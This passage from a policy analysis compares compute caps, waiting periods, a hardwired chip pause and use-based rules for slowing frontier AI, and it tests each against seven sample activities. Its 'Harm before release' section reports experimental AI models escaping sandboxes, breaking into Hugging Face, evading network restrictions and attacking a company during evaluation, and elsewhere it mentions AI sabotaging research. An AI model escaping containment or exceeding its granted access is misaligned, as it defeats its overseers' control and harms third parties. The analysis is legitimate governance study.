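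Verification is the weakest part of the November plan. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a company determined to mislead its auditors, and they worry most about misclassified work and compute outside the company's records. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%. This would weaken the cap, but a company at 21% would still be doing far less capabilities work than one at 66%.

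### Waiting periods

A waiting period delays the use of a new model for AI research. Anthropic's lasts 14 days, and the company may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. He argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately working on its successor.

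In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a wait of nine months, three times the upper end of Amodei's range. The group sees several advantages in a long wait. It would postpone the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train the next model to share its aims. Customers would probably get new models before the company's researchers could use them, so the public would have more warning of what AI can do. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much might also accept the rule, because if they are right, it will burden companies very little.

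That last advantage depends on how far the newest model is ahead of the previous one, because people and older models carry on with the research during the waiting period. When models improve slowly, the previous one is almost as good and the wait delays research only a little, but when they improve quickly, it may be far behind. A waiting period therefore has its greatest effect when progress is fastest, whereas most of the delay from a fixed compute share comes early.

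Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety. This makes sense because the newest model may be the best available tool for finding its own flaws and monitoring other models. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which projects qualify. The AI Futures Project would also like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

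A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August post raised two further problems. Capabilities could build up for nine months without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned, and it is hard to say when a model's training has ended. Public release during the wait would largely solve the first problem. The second is more serious because developers keep updating models after pretraining. Anthropic's wording doesn't specify whether a modest update counts as a new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and so starts another 14 days. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone would have to decide what counts as significant.

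Checking a waiting period requires more than knowing when training ended. Lifland points out that auditors would need to know that none of the company's internal jobs were running the restricted model. They would also have to check that researchers weren't getting the same help from a version the company sells or from a competitor's model. These checks require an account of the company's compute, so he regards the disclosures as a foundation for waiting periods as well as caps.

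### How much time the rules would buy

All the estimates below come from researchers at the AI Futures Project. The figures for waiting periods and the pretraining delay are medians from the group's model of AI progress.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
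| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; about 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 | About a year, for an intelligence explosion |

Full automation of AI research here means an AI that does the research as well as the best people. The later milestone, automating nearly all white-collar work, is delayed more because models are improving faster by then, so each wait holds back more progress. The figure for a 14-day wait assumes that the waiting period stays in force throughout the rapid growth in AI capability. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes a start in January 2027 and a new wait after every small improvement to a model. He calls these assumptions generous. A law that covered only significantly more capable models would probably cause less delay.

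The ranges of possible outcomes around the medians are also wide. All the figures come from people who want AI development to slow down and who prefer compute caps to the alternatives, and the estimates favour caps. The estimates still deserve consideration, but researchers with other assumptions should try to reproduce them before anyone bases a law on a particular number of days. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, because cutting most of a company's research compute would plausibly slow it more than making its researchers use a slightly older model for two weeks.

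The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days for each generation of Claude is hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. The waits would total 84 days, which he considers a trivial amount of extra time before a likely catastrophe. He also objects that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry but won't adopt that wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

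Häggström's calculation is more favorable to Anthropic than Lifland's because it counts each wait as a complete stop. In Lifland's model, research continues with older models, and the delay is about four weeks even at the later milestone. Häggström is therefore right that the delay is small, and it is even smaller than he calculates.

But Amodei presents the 14 days as "an experiment" and a "first small step", and it is fairer to judge them that way. A trial could show whether staff follow the rule, how often they need the safety exemption and how much their work slows down. Lifland, who wants a much longer wait, also sees value in the practice. Two weeks is a reasonable length for a trial, but far too short to protect against runaway self-improvement. Anthropic would have to publish the results for other companies or legislators to learn much from the trial.

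Larger delays could let China catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped completely, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. ChinaTalk similarly estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help. It expects limits on compute or automated research to reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. Each advance takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a large cut in compute causes a smaller delay than one might expect. A cap that delayed American companies by a year could still use up most of the margin, so the AI Futures Project wants an international agreement to follow.

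The United States may also lack the legal power to impose such a cap quickly. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that the government could already require companies to slow down. A commenter on the post replied that no existing law mentions compute shares or limits on training, and that the Defense Production Act exists to make factories produce more, not less. The commenter expected an enforceable rule to take four to six years. Another commenter pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Either way, a legal cap was never likely by January 2027, only weeks after Dean and Larsen published their plan. The year's delay was realistic only if companies adopted the cap voluntarily.

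### The seven test activities under a cap and a waiting period

The table assumes that a 15% cap applies only to frontier companies and that one of them has a million H100-equivalents, of which it can use 150,000 for capabilities work. The waiting period is Amodei's 60 to 90 days, with an exemption for safety work like Anthropic's.

| No. | Activity | Under the 15% cap | Under the waiting period |
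|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pretraining a new general-purpose model, 10^27 FLOP | Allowed, but takes at least 192 days instead of 90 | Allowed, without help from a model still in its waiting period |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning on an older model, 10^24 FLOP | Allowed; uses under 1% of the capped chips | Allowed; a much more capable result would start a new wait |
| 3 | Fine-tuning an open-weight model, 10^21 FLOP | Outside the cap for a university or small firm | Unaffected, unless it contributes to a future frontier model |
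| 4 | Training a protein-structure model, 10^23 FLOP | Outside the cap for a university; at a frontier company, depends on how auditors class it | Probably unaffected |
| 5 | An interpretability experiment on a frontier model | Allowed; counts towards the cap if it also improves capabilities | Exempt as safety work |
| 6 | Serving an existing model to customers | Allowed; counts towards the cap if the company trains on the output | Allowed |
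| 7 | Using an existing model to design and run experiments for its successor | Allowed within the cap | Prohibited until the model's wait ends, then unlimited |

The pretraining run would take 192 days only if the company used every chip the cap allows for capabilities work and did no other capabilities work in that time. In practice it would also need chips for the experiments that make the run worthwhile, so it would take longer or train a smaller model. Under the August example, with only 5% of compute left for capabilities, the same run would take 576 days. Neither cap prohibits the run, so a company that thought it important enough could still go ahead.

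A small amount of reinforcement learning on an older model fits easily within the compute cap, even if it makes the model much more capable. The cap makes such gains rarer, because researchers have less compute to find out which training methods work, but it can't prevent a gain from training that fits within it.

The cap may also discourage some useful safety research. If an interpretability experiment improves both safety and capabilities, Dean and Larsen's definition counts all of it as capabilities research, so it competes with training for scarce chips. A company trying to keep its models competitive would be tempted to drop the experiment first. The waiting period is less restrictive for such work, but someone has to judge whether it really is safety research.

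Both rules cover the seventh activity, automated AI research, which limits on single training runs mostly miss. The cap limits how many chips this research can use at any time, whichever model does it. The waiting period stops a company from using its newest model for the research for two or three months, after which it can run as many copies as it has chips for. A government worried about recursive self-improvement would have good reason to use both, since the cap limits the volume of automated research and the wait gives people time to examine a new model before the company uses it for research.

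## Limits on chips and data centres

A cap on research compute works only while auditors can see what a company's chips are doing. In an October 2026 working paper, more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year "hardwired" pause that would depend less on auditors over time, because it would replace the chips. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which are of no practical use for training them. As inference-only chips became plentiful, governments would retire the existing training-capable chips.

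The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at the University of California, Berkeley, helped write the plan and explained it to Nautilus. They also defended it in a Mint article with the economist Barry Eichengreen.

### What training needs and inference does not

Inference needs only the forward pass, while training also needs a backward pass and an update to the weights. A chip used for training therefore has to store intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them, and it must be able to overwrite the weights. In a large training run, according to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, each chip also has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin.

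A model writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. The speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can fetch those weights. Nvidia's general-purpose chips, known as GPUs, can both train models and run them. Holliday describes an inference-only chip, which would run models but restrict the operations that training requires.

Specialised inference chips already exist, but they were designed for speed at inference rather than to prevent training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers could probably repurpose some of them for training without much effort. Others may already be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in an inflexible order. The paper estimates that inference-only chips are one to four years away and rates their feasibility as medium.

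One difficulty with inference-only chips is that a stage of inference resembles training. Before a model starts its answer, it processes the whole prompt at once. *Tools For The Job* explains that this keeps a chip's arithmetic units fully occupied, while generating tokens leaves them idle until data arrives from memory. Nvidia's newest inference racks therefore use GPUs for the prompt and specialised chips for the answer. An inference-only chip would also have to process prompts quickly, so its designers couldn't prevent training just by slowing the arithmetic. They would have to restrict something else, such as the connections between chips or the ability to change weights.

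### Chips confined to approved models

Building a model into a chip is the surest way to control which model the chip runs. Taalas, a Toronto startup, has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Its HC1 chip stores the model's weights permanently in its transistors. Taalas claims the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times the speed of an Nvidia H200, but *Hardwired*, a profile of the company, found no independent tests. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 of these chips.

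Few companies want such a chip today, because a better model usually appears within months. The Mint article points out that a pause would remove this drawback. The HC1 also needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors into one unit. If larger versions didn't need them either, governments could restrict the use of both in AI chips without cutting off the supply of inference.

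Holliday would also consider chips that run only models that have passed safety standards. A programmable chip could, for example, check for a regulator's digital signature before loading a model. Regulators could then approve a corrected model without requiring new chips, but the check would have to withstand a decade of attempts to break it.

Even a model built into a chip can change somewhat. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* reports that nobody can correct or fine-tune such a model without making a new chip. *Hardwired*, however, reports that the HC1 has memory for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust a model's behaviour. Both can be right, since an adapter does not change the built-in weights. Regulators would need to approve the adapters as well as the model.

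The approval requirement matters most if a dangerous model already exists when the pause begins. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that governance would then have to focus on inference, and that measures aimed at training would matter less. Inference-only chips that could run any model would make the problem worse by making the dangerous model cheaper to use.

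### Why the supply chain is easier to control than the chips

The plan relies on the same concentrated supply chain as other compute limits, but would use it to end chip production rather than track it. Each of ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. The chips also depend on high-purity quartz and refined rare earths from a few places.

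China has come closest to building the whole chip supply chain at home. Fithian told Nautilus that the country can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of how large and complex it would have to be. They would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track.

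Some factories that make AI chips also make advanced chips for phones and laptops. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that inspectors could let phone and laptop chip production continue while checking that it didn't include AI chips. The hardwired pause would be harder to inspect, because inspectors would have to tell two kinds of AI chip apart and would probably need to examine the designs as well as the factory's output.

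### Why the pause could last ten years

Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. Using the same methods, the run would take three to five years with a tenth of those chips and more than 30 years with a hundredth. Anyone evading the limits this way would also have to convince outsiders for all that time that the chips were being used for something else.

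A pause that lets ordinary AI chips accumulate becomes less secure every year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040 while their computing power keeps growing. Each year, a secret programme would need less time to reach the capability level at which the pause began, even if it started no closer to that level. A hardwired pause avoids most of this problem, because the new chips can't train frontier models and the old ones gradually go out of use.

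It would also leave fewer idle training chips for companies to switch on when the pause ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's warning that unused compute could lead to very fast progress after an agreement expires. In the paper's own model, however, catching up quickly shortens the time a lab spends with partly dangerous AI models, so an early pause can reduce total risk even if nobody learns anything from it. That result assumes that danger rises only in proportion to speed. If danger rises faster than that, a rush after the pause could do more harm.

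The authors say the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, the rate the MIRI authors cite, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two chips after ten years. A pause would slow that improvement by making large experiments harder, but the plan contains no general limit on research into better algorithms. Ten years therefore seems optimistic unless governments restrict that research too.

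### The chips that already exist

Ending production would not affect the chips already in data centres, and inference-only replacements will not be ready for some time. The American startup Etched was still validating its first inference chip in the summer of 2026, according to FrenchWeb's *OLIX, FRACTILE, ETCHED*. Its British rival OLIX had not finished designing one and hoped to deliver systems in 2027. Neither company was trying to make a chip that couldn't train. So for perhaps several years, a hardwired pause would be an ordinary training ban that depended on inspections.

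Fithian accepts that governments would need to find and register "the vast majority" of existing chips. He expects paper trails to help, because chips are expensive and businesses report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions. That should work well for finding the chips of law-abiding companies, but less well for finding those of a government that wants to hide its purchases. *The Closing Window* says new production is much easier to track than chips already sold.

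Even a good census could miss many chips. If the world had 10 million training-capable chips and inspectors found 98% of them, the 200,000 they missed would be roughly as many as were used to train Astra. These would pose little danger if they were scattered among thousands of owners, but one government might hold most of them. Fithian says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI, which makes it harder for China to cheat but gives Beijing more reason to worry about hidden American chips.

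Registered chips would need inspection as well. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks on where chips are, who is using them and whether that use is prohibited. They think the United States could introduce these checks within about a year. They designed the checks for export controls but suggest that the same methods could help monitor international agreements. Fithian concedes that the tools for verifying a pause will take time to become reliable, but argues that large violations are much easier to catch than small ones.

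Some critics think any such system would be intolerable. When Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training in November, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Hodak's objection applies more to the transition than to the period after it, since watching a few factories takes far less surveillance than watching every computer. The hardwired pause also targets runs that need huge fleets of chips, so it can allow small runs that no one could detect.

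Politics may be harder than verification. The paper assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is doing so. It argues that neither would necessarily cheat, because they would be in a repeated game, in which the losses from a collapsed agreement could outweigh any immediate gain, but it acknowledges that policymakers may lack the patience. A country that expected one breakthrough to give it a lasting lead would also care less about future rounds.

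### Reinforcement learning

The distinction between training and inference chips fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where much of the work is inference. By the count given earlier, generating outputs and running the reference copy account for 4 of every 10 operations. They probably take up a larger share of the time, since generating text is slow for the number of operations it requires. During the transition, then, inspectors couldn't rule out training just because a cluster was doing mostly inference.

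After the transition, an inference chip's usefulness for reinforcement learning would depend on its type. Reinforcement learning changes the model after each round, and the next outputs have to come from a version close to the latest one. A chip with fixed weights can't run the updated versions unless the changes fit into an adapter. A programmable inference chip could run them if it accepted new weights, and only the updates would then need training-capable chips.

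The argument from scale doesn't help much here, because it concerns runs well beyond today's frontier, and the second test activity needs only 1,000 H100s for 29 days. If a run that small can make an old model much more capable, the pause would need a separate rule for it, like the one in the MIRI draft.

### What science and customers would lose

Scientists also train models, and they would lose access to suitable chips as governments retired the hardware. The authors propose "scientific preserves", internationally governed facilities where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. A university could train a protein model there, but a drug company might not want to because transparency could reveal its methods to competitors.

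Someone would have to decide which projects qualified and how many chips each preserve should have. A preserve with 100,000 chips would be one of the few places where a government that broke the agreement could train a frontier model, so several smaller preserves in different countries would be safer.

Customers would have to keep using old models. A model fixed in 2027 could look up later events, but people might discover security flaws or harmful behaviour that an adapter couldn't correct, and replacing the chips would then be slow and costly. Programmable chips would make corrections easy, but might also be easier to convert to training. The authors allow for both kinds, and governments would have to choose between them for each product.

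The Mint article acknowledges that the companies whose models won approval could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators prevented them from exploiting their position. It responds to the complaint that the plan would slow AI down by saying that this is the purpose.

### Halting data-centre construction

A simpler way to limit computing capacity is to stop building data centres. In December 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building them for AI, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. Nautilus discussed with Fithian and Holliday how data-centre bans might help a hardwired pause.

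A moratorium on construction would not stop companies from training models. A company with a million H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days and then start another. It could also move chips from customers to research, or replace old chips with faster ones in the same building. A moratorium that also covered expansions and replacements would prevent those upgrades, but companies could still train on the machines they already had.

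| Rule | Training on existing machines | New capacity for training | New capacity for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired pause | Frontier training stops | Stops, except for preserves | Grows with inference-only chips |
| Moratorium on data-centre construction | Continues | Limited to existing buildings | Limited to existing buildings |
| AI Futures Project's stopgap: all compute to customers | Stops | Not used while the rule lasts | Can grow |

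A moratorium could still slow AI considerably over several years, because the largest training runs have used more chips each year. But it would restrict ordinary services as much as frontier research, and if only one country adopted it, companies could build elsewhere. The LessWrong post *we need a hardware moratorium now* argues for controlling chip factories rather than data centres, which are much easier to hide. The Institute for Progress wants the government to be able to pace automated AI research, but it also recommends that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in America. Those positions are compatible, since the number of data centres doesn't determine how companies use them.

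### The seven test activities under a hardwired pause

The authors have not applied their plan to these cases, so some of the results depend on how a treaty would define "new frontier model".

| No. | Activity | During the transition | After governments retire the old chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pretraining a new general-purpose model, 10^27 FLOP | Prohibited; inspectors monitor large clusters | Impractical without a large hidden stock of chips |
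| 2 | Reinforcement learning on an older model, 10^24 FLOP | Unclear whether the result is a new frontier model | Difficult, depending on the type of inference chip |
| 3 | Fine-tuning an open-weight model, 10^21 FLOP | Probably allowed, and hard to detect | Possible on leftover chips, or with adapters if the rules allow them |
| 4 | Training a protein-structure model, 10^23 FLOP | Probably allowed on registered chips | In a scientific preserve |
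| 5 | An interpretability experiment on a frontier model | Allowed | Often only in a preserve |
| 6 | Serving an existing model to customers | Allowed | Allowed on inference-only chips, perhaps for approved models only |
| 7 | Using an existing model to design and run experiments for its successor | Design allowed; large training experiments prohibited | Design allowed; few chips available for training experiments |

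Interpretability research could suffer, probably more than intended. Researchers often need to read or alter a model's internal calculations, and some methods use the same backward pass as training. A chip built to prevent training might also block these experiments, in which case safety researchers would compete with biologists for places in the preserves.

Holliday argues that inference-only chips would stop a model from training its successor just as they would stop a person. That is an advantage over a waiting period, which ends after a few months. But an existing model could still write better software tools for itself, spend longer on each problem or look for more efficient training methods. The chips would delay the use of those methods, but any that researchers found during the pause would be available to everyone when it ended.

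## Limits on use and release, with development left free

An inference-only chip would block both harmless and dangerous training runs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would rather see governments regulate how people use AI and leave its development mostly alone. They argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay treats AI as a powerful technology that spreads gradually and stays under human control, rather than as an approaching superintelligence.

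President Trump and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also oppose a general slowdown. Trump wants to beat China, and Zuckerberg thinks companies already have enough reason to be careful. Amodei rejects a general pause too, but would let the government block training.

### Why the use matters more than the model

Suppose a criminal uses AI to trick a company's employee by email. Software collects personal details from social media, a model writes a friendly message, and other software tries any password the victim gives away. The model receives only a request for a persuasive email, which could have come from a marketing department, so it can't refuse all such requests from criminals without also refusing marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mainly on defences where the attack arrives, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

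Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials, which would also stop attackers who had never used AI.

The email example depends on a person assembling the attack from harmless pieces. It applies less well to a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal, because the criminal no longer has to supply the dangerous combination of steps. The ability to do this is part of OpenAI's definition of its Critical level.

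Limits on development also take useful tools away from defenders. Google, for example, has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed software unusual inputs to find flaws. If a law stopped the development of better models, determined attackers might train their own while defenders went without. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have found flaws for years at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had the advantage of deeper access to their own systems.

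That history is encouraging, but it includes a period when teenagers could bring down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause trouble too, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences. Their argument depends on defenders catching up before the damage becomes too great.

### What the rules would restrict

The narrowest rules would prohibit specific uses, such as fraud or letting a model decide certain cases without human review. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, observes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. A government could accept their whole argument about catastrophic risk and still pass such laws.

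A stricter rule would require companies to test a model before selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary evaluations before release a fairly modest step that can give defenders time to prepare. They object to licensing, which gives officials continuing authority over which models companies may release. Requiring models to pass a test would come close to licensing.

A rule could also restrict access to a model's dangerous functions while leaving the rest on sale. In a staged release, the developer first gives a new model, or its riskiest abilities, to a few trusted users and widens access later. OpenAI did this with Astra, limiting the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Staging can give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool.

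Narayanan and Kapoor think restricted access may help in the short run, but estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If an open model matched a restricted one after six months, a hospital that needed a year to replace its old software would still be vulnerable. Staged release therefore has to come with money and help for the organisations slowest to fix their systems.

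### Who gains from a power to stop research

Licences and audits cost small companies almost as much as large ones. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a startup with $20 million would spend all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that limiting who can build powerful models would leave more products dependent on the same few. A flaw in one model could then expose every product built on it, as flaws in Microsoft Windows exposed computers to worms in the 2000s. Safety research would also suffer, because only the companies' own staff would have deep access to the best models.

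Supporters of open-weight development want the opposite. Open models let outside researchers study risks and give customers alternatives to the largest companies. Zuckerberg, who runs one of those companies, made the related argument that the power and benefits of advanced AI should be spread widely rather than held by a handful of companies, institutions or governments. He made it in an August essay, reported in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026).

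David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Amodei's call for a slowdown smacked of "regulatory capture", an attempt to use rules to hold back newer rivals. Trump instead wondered why industry leaders would ask for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. These objections are hard to reconcile, since the same rule is unlikely to both protect the leading companies and ruin them.

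The objection that regulation favors incumbents is strong against licensing. It is weaker against a ceiling on the very largest training runs, because a ceiling would not burden most small firms. It could still help whichever developer had the best model when it took effect, as Bellamy warned.

### Could officials abuse the power?

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper worry is government overreach. They call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A pause imposed by emergency order would do all three. They think a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they note that estimates of AI catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude.

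Their main precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself access to private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits on AI to spread in a similar way. To keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available, a government would first have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to capable ones, and might end up controlling which research people could publish. They see an early warning in the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where those measures would stop, which is a fair demand. The MIRI draft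 treaty sets numerical limits, but its director-general can change them at short notice.

Officials could still abuse their power if development were left free. Even if they couldn't stop a training run, they could ruin a company by refusing to approve its product. A published compute limit may leave less room for favouritism than a case-by-case judgement about whether a model is safe to sell. Concern about abuse is a much better argument for bans on named uses and tests with fixed criteria than for licensing releases.

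### Falling behind China

Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins." Zuckerberg's August essay warned that any policy delaying American releases, even by a month, could seriously damage the country's lead, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. That objection applies to a pause and might apply even more strongly to mandatory testing before release, since a company could keep training in private while its foreign rivals took its customers.

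*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI is a normal technology but argues that their policy conclusions may still be right. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up their offensive ones. So the case for leaving development free doesn't require believing that AI is ordinary.

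Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about a race. They argue that a country that adopts AI carelessly will suffer most of the resulting accidents itself, which gives it a reason to be careful. They compare this to nuclear power, which never produced an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. Their comparison excludes military AI and cyberattacks, where Trump's argument is strongest.

The rivalry argument counts much more against a national stop than against a joint one, but Trump has shown little interest in a joint one. "Why would I want to do anything?" he said of cooperation with China (The Korea Times, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Gold (2026) notes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" puts him at odds even with Xi Jinping.

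### Restraint without a law

On 29 September Trump promised to "never stifle" AI's growth. His administration relies on a voluntary accord with six companies that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The administration's AI task force has also told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

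On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. One aim of the controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That concern applies before release too, so the administration's focus now extends somewhat beyond finished products, though it still rejects limits on development.

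Zuckerberg's version relies on incentives. He argues that customers won't want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies face large liability if their models cause harm. His example is Meta's Muse AI agent, which the company held back for several months to make it safer. In a post reported in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he points out that Meta did not ask its rivals to delay their products first. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, similarly calls safety an engineering problem and says companies should not release products they aren't confident are safe, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

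Rodriguez replies that no company wants to slow down first, because each week of delay lets rivals attract customers, investors and researchers with a better model. Delay would set a company back further if AI took over AI research. A company that paused for a month might then fall several months behind, because its rival could run thousands of automated researchers around the clock.

The Muse delay is some evidence that a company will accept the disadvantages of waiting. But Meta delayed a product, and a company can do that while continuing research on its next model. Zuckerberg's other commitment is more relevant to a pause. He says Meta will devote "the significant majority of compute" to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. That resembles the AI Futures Project's minimum share for customers, except that Meta sets the share itself and no regulator can enforce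 it.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), the breach drew attention to what could happen if developers lost control. OpenAI had not released the models, so a rule on sales would not have applied. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also attacked a real company during an evaluation in early August, Punto Informatico reports.

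Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system has to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI did much the same after its models broke into Hugging Face, when it stopped some of its training and rebuilt its safeguards. But those models had gained access that nobody had trusted them with, and another OpenAI agent got past network restrictions in September.

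Defenders of free development have several answers. Sacks says companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. That exposure could also make them careful with unreleased models. Stronger security at the target helps against any intruder, whether a person, a released model or an experimental one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI models as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

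Those answers are reasonable for break-ins that victims can discover and repair. They are much less convincing for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero. But it might also be large, and in that case a policy that waits for proof works badly.

A law could cover internal use as well as sales. Companies would then need to meet safety conditions before their staff used a new model for research. It would be hard to keep such a law from also covering training, because reinforcement learning involves running the model, often with access to tools. If every run counted as use, the law would restrict much of training.

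Theft is a problem for any rule that takes effect only at release, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission and try to remove its safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor think this supports their own position, since a society that relies on keeping AI in a few hands is badly prepared for a leak. They also believe adversaries can match the best models within months anyway, in which case a theft would bring the danger forward only by those months.

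But defenders need those months, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at funding and coordinating better defences. A legal duty to protect the weights of unreleased models would reduce the risk without stopping any research. It seems a sensible addition even for people who reject every other limit on development.

They also acknowledge that some of their recommendations, including open model releases, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. The 2026 break-ins are the kind of evidence that should prompt governments to reconsider how much to leave to companies before release, although the break-ins don't refute their view of AI.

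### The seven test activities under limits on use and release

The table is based on a hypothetical law that bans certain uses, requires tests before a frontier model goes on sale, and restricts access to dangerous functions. Work inside a company doesn't count as use here.

| No. | Activity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pretraining a new general-purpose model, 10^27 FLOP | Allowed; the company must test the model before selling it |
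| 2 | Reinforcement learning on an older model, 10^24 FLOP | Allowed; the improved version may need new tests before sale |
| 3 | Fine-tuning an open-weight model, 10^21 FLOP | Allowed; the law still prohibits harmful uses of the result |
| 4 | Training a protein-structure model, 10^23 FLOP | Allowed; DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences |
| 5 | An interpretability experiment on a frontier model | Allowed |
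| 6 | Serving an existing model to customers | Allowed within limits on uses and functions |
| 7 | Using an existing model to design and run experiments for its successor | Allowed |

Limits on use and release restrict scientists less than the MIRI draft or the hardwired pause would. The protein laboratory can train its model without an inspector's approval, and the safety researchers don't have to compete for a place in a preserve to run their experiment.

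Rules on sale would do little about a fine-tuned model that its maker never sold. The government would have to catch harmful uses or rely on the target's defences. If the maker published the weights, others might copy them before any testing took place.

The law would restrict what a customer could do with a model but not how the developer used the same model to build its successor. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept this because they expect people to remain in control as AI spreads. For anyone who fears recursive self-improvement, the law leaves out the activity that most needs a limit.

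## Does training compute still identify the most dangerous models?

A compute ceiling makes sense only if the training runs it prohibits are the ones most likely to produce dangerous models. That was a reasonable assumption in early 2024, when most of a language model's ability came from one big pretraining run. Developers have since found several ways to add ability outside that run.

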